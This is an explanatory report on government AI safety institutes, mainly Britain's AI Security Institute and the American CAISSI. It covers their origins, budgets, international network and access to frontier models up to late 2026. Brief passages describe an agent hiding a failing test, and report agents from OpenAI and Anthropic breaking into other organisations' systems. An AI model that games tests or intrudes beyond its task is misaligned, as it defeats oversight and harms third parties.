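# Government AI safety institutes and public spending on alignment research and automated testing

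## What AI safety institutes are and which risks they were set up to address

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises policymakers. It usually has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. The first one opened in the United Kingdom in November 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). About a dozen governments now have an institute or something similar. The American one, inside the Commerce Department, has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

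### Frontier models and the research on them

The institutes mostly test general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, generating images or producing computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. There is no exact cutoff. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no threshold for their size or the computing power used to train them. It also includes agents, which are systems that use tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. A definition that changes every few months makes laws harder to draft, but it suits a body responsible for testing the newest and most capable systems.

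Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. One technique that Bengio and colleagues credit with large recent gains lets a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. The AI Security Institute summarizes it as work on how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to improve that. For an agent that repairs software, getting it to fix harder bugs is capability research, while finding out whether it reports a bug it can't fix or deletes the test that exposed the bug without saying so is alignment research. The two overlap in practice, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is also a better product.

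Downside risk is the chance of a very bad outcome, considered apart from the average benefit. Suppose a government can choose between two technologies. One brings in £100 billion for certain. The other has a 95% chance of bringing in £120 billion and a 5% chance of losing £280 billion. Both are worth the same on average (0.95 × 120 − 0.05 × 280 = 100), so averages alone give no reason to prefer either, but the second carries a downside risk, the 5% chance of a huge loss. These figures are made up, and nobody has figures this precise for AI, but most of the institutes' work concerns how likely a very bad outcome is, what it would look like, and whether anything can reduce the risk.

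### Misuse, loss of control and wider social harm

Misuse means that someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. Bengio and colleagues include scams, fraud, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The strength of the evidence varies a lot among these. For cyberattacks, AI companies' own security analyses show criminals and state-linked groups using the tools. For biological weapons, the evidence is mostly that tests could not rule out meaningful help to a novice, which led several companies to add extra safeguards to models they released in 2025. This is much weaker evidence than a recorded attack, but it would make little sense to wait for an attack before acting.

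Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, and they cannot readily stop or correct it. This can happen without a malicious user. The risk was largely theoretical when the first institutes opened, but it is less so now. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes two incidents from 2026: OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. Neither incident came near a permanent loss of control, but in both, agents did damage that nobody had asked for.

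Wider social harms often arise without a faulty model or a single person responsible. Bengio and colleagues discuss effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, and are concerned that people will come to rely on AI for judgements they used to make themselves. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh see such effects building up gradually in employment and education. They also judge that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already cause harm, but that researchers still understand little about what could trigger a catastrophe.

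The institutes have put most of their effort into misuse and loss of control, partly because the harms are severe and partly because these risks are easier to test for before release. A tester can give a model a hacking exercise and score the result in an afternoon, but no test before release can show how the model will affect graduate hiring. Bengio and colleagues call the wider difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The case for a public testing body is largely that it should ease this dilemma by producing some of the evidence sooner.

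### How the institutes began

According to the OECD's database of national AI policies, Britain's AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team that started work in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the autumn it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, with three jobs: assessing risks from advanced models, finding uses for AI in public services, and building up Britain's AI capabilities. Markson (2023) explains in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the government then moved the safety research and evaluations to the new AI Safety Institute and kept the other two jobs in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as ordinary policy work. So the institute began, at least on paper, with no duty to promote AI.

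The launch coincided with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). The declaration singled out misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as frontier risks, and acknowledged broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023) calls the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in its ministerial foreword. President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in the same year and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

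### Why the names changed

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), presents the new name as a better description of what the team had always done. He listed the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. He wrote that other parts of his department, not the institute, dealt with free speech, bias and discrimination. The OECD says the change broadened the mandate to include cyber threats. Kyle's version seems closer to the truth, because the Bletchley text already covered cybersecurity and misuse, and only the crime team was new. Kyle also kept loss of control in scope, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as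 from people misusing them.

The American change came on 3 June 2025 and was more political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security and turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as largely unchanged. Both readings fit CAISI's list of duties. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But Lutnick also told it to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, which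 is closer to trade negotiation than to safety research.

The third name followed President Trump's September 2026 directive that federal agencies use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that researchers normally reserve that term for AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. The centre's duties hardly changed. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the same as Lutnick's 2025 list, with "SI" for "AI".

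An institute's name is a poor guide to how much its government wants it to do. Trump had opposed public intervention in AI development, yet in May 2026 his administration turned to evaluating new models before their release. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) attributes this change to Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software.

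### What an institute does

An institute may do four jobs, and AISI does all of them. It tests leading models before and after release, for instance to see how far they can assist a cyberattack or how well their safeguards against helping with harmful requests hold up. It runs its own research, including work on alignment, and gives away software such as Inspect, its toolkit for building and running evaluations. It funds outside researchers, with more than £15 million in grants. It also has an advisory role, which involves briefing ministers and allied governments and supplying part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*.

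Few of its counterparts cover the whole range of activities. CAISI lists testing, collaborative research with industry and much work on voluntary standards, but no grants to outside researchers.

AI safety institutes are generally not regulators. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares their work with that of the US road safety agency, which crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the results and prescribes national standards. An AI safety institute can run similar tests, but it has no standards to impose afterwards, and it usually needs the developer to give it access to the model. AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. When British ministers promised stronger protections in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the plans contained "no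 new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The EU AI Office is the big exception. It evaluates models but is also a regulator, enforcing the obligations that the EU's AI Act places on companies offering general-purpose models.

A company's own safety team knows the model far better than any outsider. It can work on the model during training, and the company's managers can hold back a release. But the firm that pays the team also sells the model. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and most such measures remain voluntary. An institute has no product to sell, can compare models from rival firms, and can draw on people and information that a company cannot. AISI's partners, for example, include the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

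Private evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, run many of the same kinds of test. Government institutes differ from them mainly in official standing and durability. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that an independent evaluator needs freedom to choose its methods and report its findings, the practical means to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts. A government can provide the last two more easily than a charity that depends on short-term grants. The first is not guaranteed, because a government can put pressure on its own institute. CAISSI, which has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research.

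### The main institutes in 2026

The dates below mark each institute's public launch or announcement, and some institutes took months longer to start work. Britain's entry changed in July 2026, when the UK government broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (*Machinery of Government changes*).

| Institute | Founding date | Host body | Main job | In 2026 |
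|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | Testing, research and grants | Coordinates the international network |
| US: CAISSI | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Tests for national security risks; voluntary standards | Renamed; no permanent leader |
| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Enforcing the AI Act for general-purpose models | Network member |
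| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods and guidance | Network member |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Testing methods, including across languages | Published advice on testing whole AI systems |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Carrying out and funding research | Published advice on what evaluators should disclose |
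| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Evaluation and research | Network member; Seoul hosted the July meeting |
| Kenya: AI Safety Institute | In the network from November 2024 | Kenyan government | Test tasks and language expertise | Network member |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | Coordinating state evaluation and security work | Published advice on setting priorities |
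| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Research through partner universities | Outside the network |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No single host; a grouping of research bodies | Research and international dialogue | Member body Beijing-AISI co-led a report in November |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Monitoring, testing and advice to government | Signed a partnership with AISI in May |

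China's association fits the category least well, because it represents Chinese research institutes in international discussions and has no central testing laboratory comparable to AISI's. Australia, the latest country to found an institute, put "safety" in the institute's name nine months after Britain dropped the word from the name of its own.

### The international network

Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US; India and China do not belong. In December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It mainly works to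 agree on how to test AI. By early 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members had agreed that evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before building it, describe the method so that others can repeat it, estimate uncertainty, and check whether safeguards work in more than one language. They had not agreed on how much of a dangerous test to publish, since the details could help an attacker. At their meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they had their first joint guidance document, written for outside evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

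The network has also tested models jointly, in three published exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues reviewed the records and found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools every time. In the exercise on safety in different languages, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. By the third exercise, on agents, Kenya was building its own tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is still no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth cannot fully explain which countries ran models. The United States did not take part in the third exercise. The automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Most Telugu and Hindi speakers live in India, which had no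 institute taking part that could catch the errors.

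## What governments spend on the institutes and on AI capability

Testing requires computing power and staff who could earn more at an AI company, and the governments in the network pay for very different amounts of both. Britain set aside £66 million for AISI in the 2025–26 financial year, compared with CAISSI's $10 million a year. Both governments put several times as much into making AI more capable or getting people to use it, though the multiple depends heavily on what counts as safety.

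### Britain's budget for AISI

The best figures for AISI are in the plans of DSIT, which it was part of until July 2026. In October 2025, DSIT published its research budgets up to 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025). After the £66 million for 2025–26, AISI was to get £60 million a year for four years, a total of £240 million over that period. DSIT said in a footnote that this would "maintain current operations".

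In cash terms that is a 9% cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy only what £56.5 million buys in 2026–27, and the models that AISI has to test will be far more capable by then. DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation over the same period. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious long-shot research, was to rise from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30. AISI's £240 million is about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT planned to spend on research and development over the four years, and less than half of what the National Measurement System gets for maintaining the country's measurement standards.

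These figures are plans, and actual spending may differ. DSIT warned that it would move money between years, and away from programmes that underspent or underperformed. Anyone tracing AISI's money after mid-2026 will also need the Cabinet Office's accounts.

DSIT (2026) reported in its accounts for 2025–26 that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. If each technical employee costs £200,000 a year, including pensions and overheads, a hundred of them would cost £20 million. That is less than a third of the £66 million budget, leaving the rest for other staff, computing and grants. AISI's Challenge Fund, for example, has £5 million to award in grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so it can support at least 25 projects. AISI also leads the £27 million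 Alignment Project.

The freeze didn't last. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, although it does for some smaller items, such as £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute. If AISI spends the £120 million over the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, its budget will rise from £60 million a year to £100 million. That would give it £360 million over the four years of the 2025 plan, 50% more than DSIT had intended. If the money has to last six years, the budget will rise to £80 million a year.

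The technology trade association techUK had asked for this increase before the Budget, and welcomed it as a win in *Budget Bytes* (2026). In the United States, OpenAI, whose models the institutes test, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News.

### The American centre's budget

CAISI's budget is much smaller. For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through the centre. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes both phrases. The $55 million is the minimum for all of NIST's AI work, but NIST could give the centre less than $10 million and still follow Congress's instructions.

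The centre had also received $10 million in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget therefore did not change from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, while the models it tests went from answering questions to breaking into other companies' computers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts Healey's £120 million top-up for Britain's institute to $161 million, enough to fund the centre for 16 years at its current budget. At the same exchange rate, AISI's planned £60 million a year is about $80 million, eight times the centre's allocation.

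President Trump's administration has asked for a large increase, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The update doesn't explain why its starting figure is $1 million higher than the one Congress used. But the same budget would cut NIST's overall funding by 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding local projects that members of Congress add for their districts and states.

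Not all of the $28 million is for safety. The uses Gates and Szakal list include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also the analysis of Chinese models, the spread of American AI abroad and America's "technological and marketplace dominance". Testing a Chinese model for hidden weaknesses may serve both safety and trade policy, and the published request doesn't divide the money between the two.

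Congress has so far offered less. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) allows up to $15 million. Out of that, NIST must run a grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying their location, which helps enforce export controls but does not test models. The increase for testing could therefore be well below the $5 million the headline figures suggest.

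On 12 November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill. The summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and does not mention the centre. By mid-November the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

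As of early December, CAISI has no 2027 appropriation. Congress had passed no regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to the Congressional Research Service analysis in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December and mostly holds spending at 2026 levels, which for CAISI means roughly $10 million a year until Congress agrees on something else.

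### Authorising money and appropriating it

Press reports on the centre also mention $20 million and $100 million a year, but these figures come from authorising bills, which do not provide money. Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. It first passes an authorising law, which sets up the programme, states its purpose and often names a sum that Congress may later spend. That sum is a target or a limit, and it does not allow an agency to spend anything. The money comes from an appropriation, which is worded differently. The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) opens with "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury".

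CAISI has been funded through appropriations, without an authorising law of its own. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would provide one and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but worried about endangering the bill. A month later, at a hearing in the week OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Obernolte again argued for more, telling the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that the right figure would be "closer to $100 million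 a year".

The bill would authorise $20 million for the centre, but appropriators could ignore that figure and leave the budget at about $10 million. They could also give the centre $28 million without the bill. The bill would mainly make the centre more permanent, since a commerce secretary who can rename and redirect it by press statement would find it harder to abolish once Congress had written it into law. The bill does little to settle how much money the centre should get. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) allows the commerce secretary to study the question but does not require it.

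More money would not solve all of the centre's staffing problems. Kratsios told the July hearing that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants to recruit them for short "tours of duty". Obernolte's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, and he also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap. The centre's leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials were about to leave for the White House.

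Losing three experts is serious for an institute with a $10 million annual budget. If each expert costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, that budget covers 33 of them, with almost nothing left for computing.

### Smaller budgets elsewhere

Most other institutes look more like the American centre than the British one. Canada's 2024 federal budget gave its institute C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package that included C$2 billion for computing power. Australia committed A$29.9 million to set up its institute. Singapore's institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre, which started in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general, so counting all of that as AI safety funding would be misleading.

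The same problem is larger for the EU AI Office, which supports European AI research and industry as well as evaluating and regulating AI. Its total staff or budget can't be compared with AISI's without first subtracting the share that goes to industrial policy. Japan's institute also works within a larger agency.

### Money for capability and adoption

Britain offers the clearest comparison because one spending plan covered both AISI and AI capability. In the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, the government put £2 billion into its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to expand computing power, help British AI companies and spread AI through the public sector. AISI's £240 million came out of that sum, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so its share was 12%.

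The British government's biggest investments in AI capability are in companies and computers. The Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI firms, received up to £500 million. Pinsent Masons reported that the government also promised a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the public computing service for researchers, and up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh University. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, then committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years. UKRI describes this as its largest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030.

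According to a UK Parliament budget document, DSIT received an extra £40.5 million in 2025–26 for its AI Exemplars, which are projects to use AI in public services. The increase equalled 61% of AISI's total budget for the year.

The October 2026 Budget shifted AI spending somewhat towards security. techUK puts the AI package at more than £700 million, with over £415 million for security, £140 million for the Sovereign AI Unit's investments and purchasing, and over £120 million for regional projects and wider use. AISI's £120 million is about 17% of the package. Including earlier funding, Sovereign AI gets £640 million and AISI £360 million, a ratio of 1.8 to 1, down from 2.1 to 1 before the Budget.

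American spending is harder to compare because little of it comes from one plan. In fiscal 2026 Congress gave $30 million to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which provides academics with computing power, data and software. The programme is still small, though it received three times the centre's allocation. The largest sums have only been pledged or requested. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the government pledged $5 billion in July 2026 to boost AI in publicly backed science, in a year when it expected total federal research funding to decline. The administration has also asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as part of a special defence package described in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

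The table sets some of these sums against the institute's money for the same period, or the nearest available match.

| Public money for capability or adoption | Amount | Institute's money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Sovereign AI Unit, 2025 plan | Up to £500m | £240m | 2.1 to 1 |
| UK: Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750m | £240m | 3.1 to 1 |
| UK: UKRI funding for AI, 2026–2030 | £1.6bn | £240m | 6.7 to 1 |
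| UK: rest of the AI action plan | £1.76bn | £240m | 7.3 to 1 |
| US: research computing pilot, fiscal 2026 | $30m | Up to $10m | 3 to 1 |
| US: government AI infrastructure, requested for fiscal 2027 | $46bn | $28m requested | About 1,600 to 1 |

The last row is extreme partly because it compares a one-off construction programme for the armed forces with an office's running costs. Congress had approved neither sum by early December.

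### What the ratios hide

Adding up the British rows could give a total that is too high or too low. UKRI's £1.6 billion includes some work it carries out for DSIT, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, so part of it may already be counted in DSIT's other programmes. The £1.6 billion also excludes AI spending elsewhere in UKRI's budget.

A harder problem is that a lot of research serves both capability and safety. UKRI's AI strategy covers agents, which is mostly capability work, but also explainable AI and systems that keep a human in the loop, both of which many people would call safety research. Suppose a tenth of the £1.6 billion goes to work of that kind. Counting that £160 million as safety spending gives £1.44 billion for capability and £400 million for safety, and the ratio falls from 6.7 to 3.6. Nobody outside UKRI can say whether a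 tenth is about right, and even its own staff would have to make some arbitrary decisions about individual grants. Spending on a supercomputer is even harder to classify, because the same machine can train a new model one week and run safety experiments the next.

techUK counts £415 million as security spending, but only AISI's £120 million is mainly for testing AI models and studying their risks. The £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats. The £60 million National Cyber Shield and a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities will use AI to defend networks. These three are also programmes for adopting AI. They may be excellent ways to reduce the harm that AI does, but they do nothing directly to make a model behave as intended. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a smaller item that is closer to AISI's work, £40 million for a National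 Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

Testing a product usually costs much less than developing it, and a crash-test laboratory doesn't need a car factory's budget. A large gap between spending on AI capability and spending on safety institutes therefore doesn't prove that governments are neglecting safety. Whether £60 million or £100 million a year is enough depends on how much harm more money would prevent, which can't be determined by comparing the budget with spending on supercomputers.

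Public spending on both the institutes and AI capability is small compared with private spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, a large part of it for AI data centres. techUK welcomed Britain's Sovereign AI funding but called it "modest by global AI investment standards". There is no comparable total for private safety research. Developers don't report it separately in their accounts, and they would face the same problem as UKRI in deciding what to include.

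If companies spent the equivalent of 0.1% of that $400 billion on safety, it would be $400 million a year, about five times AISI's planned budget and 40 times CAISSI's. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is giving the lab in cash. The companies set the price of those credits, so providing them may cost much less than their stated value.

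## How institutes get access to models, and whom they answer to

However large its budget, an institute can't test a model that the developer won't share. The leading American developers keep their most capable models on computers they control and give others access over the internet. Neither British nor American law requires them to give government testers access before release, so AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements. AISI also depends on the American government's consent, as it found out in 2026.

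### How a voluntary agreement works

Each agreement is between a developer and an institute. The American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the centre in May 2026, and ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that they also agreed to tests by AISI. In July the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was getting the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

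The terms on which institutes get access to models are rarely public. The clearest public outline of the American agreements is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI receives models before release and can keep testing them afterwards. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, and the agreements allow tests on classified systems. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

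Testers want the safeguards off when they measure a model's abilities, because otherwise the model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have helped. A separate test with the safeguards on shows how hard they are to bypass.

Access also varies in depth. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and sees only the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its design and its training data. An ordinary customer gets black-box access. AISI has sometimes had more. Its September 2025 account of joint work with the Americans mentioned "deep system access" from developers (cited in Whittaker, *Government–industry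 collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*).

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks, including theft of the model, leaked passwords and access that continues after the test ends. Their work, which Google supported, covers private evaluators rather than government ones. But a government laboratory that holds unreleased models from several companies is at least as attractive to foreign spies as a private evaluator.

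NIST's outline gives no minimum time for a test. AISI can work quickly. In April 2026, it published cyber test results for Anthropic's Mythos within six days of the company's announcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos*.

Much of what developers and institutes share stays confidential, sometimes even the fact that a test took place. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot list the models AISI missed.

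The developer gets the results so that it can fix problems before release, and officials get them too. In the United States, experts from several agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public sees whatever the institute publishes and whatever the developer puts in its system card, the document that describes a new model and the tests on it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

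A company can decline to take part without legal penalty. The institute can still test the model as a paying customer after its public release, but only with the safeguards on and without access to its internals. Even this is impossible if the company supplies the model only to selected partners. Developers may restrict a model this way when they consider it too dangerous for general release, so a voluntary system is weakest for the models that governments have most reason to test.

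### The American route: early access and an export ban

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework for early access. As MeriTalk describes it, developers could give the government a "covered" frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licences, permits or clearance. It also called for a classified process to measure what models can do in cyberattacks. At a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection that week, a lawmaker named the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War as the officials responsible, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. The lawmaker did not mention the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

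The administration finalised the framework in August but has not published it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Participating companies presumably know the terms, but outsiders can't check which models the framework covers, who runs the tests, or what happens when a model does badly.

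Ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. An online service can't easily establish every user's nationality. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to avoid problems in complying, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

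Two weeks later Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). General access returned on 1 July. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) fairly describes the result as de facto licensing. Early access is formally voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to grant it after seeing the government take a rival's products off the market.

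CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to ban the Anthropic model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre apparently tested the model days before the ban, but that the decision came out of a struggle for influence among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders.

### The dispute over British access

The June directive applied to foreign nationals everywhere, which would include most of AISI's staff. On 8 July Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, told Narayan that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks", according to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The delay was short, and by 25 July AISI was testing Mythos 5 and a version of GPT-5.6.

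A longer gap began on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only and left AISI out. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, and cites a Financial Times report that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. On 9 September the leader of the Liberal Democrats, Ed Davey, asked about the report in Parliament, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered in general terms about AI and national security. A government spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

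AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI was still getting some of the world's most capable models before release.

The apparent explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI,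 Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The American official's claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished testing it first.

The companies had to choose between shutting out AISI and annoying the White House. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of the Politico report. This suggests that Anthropic was following Washington's wishes more than its own.

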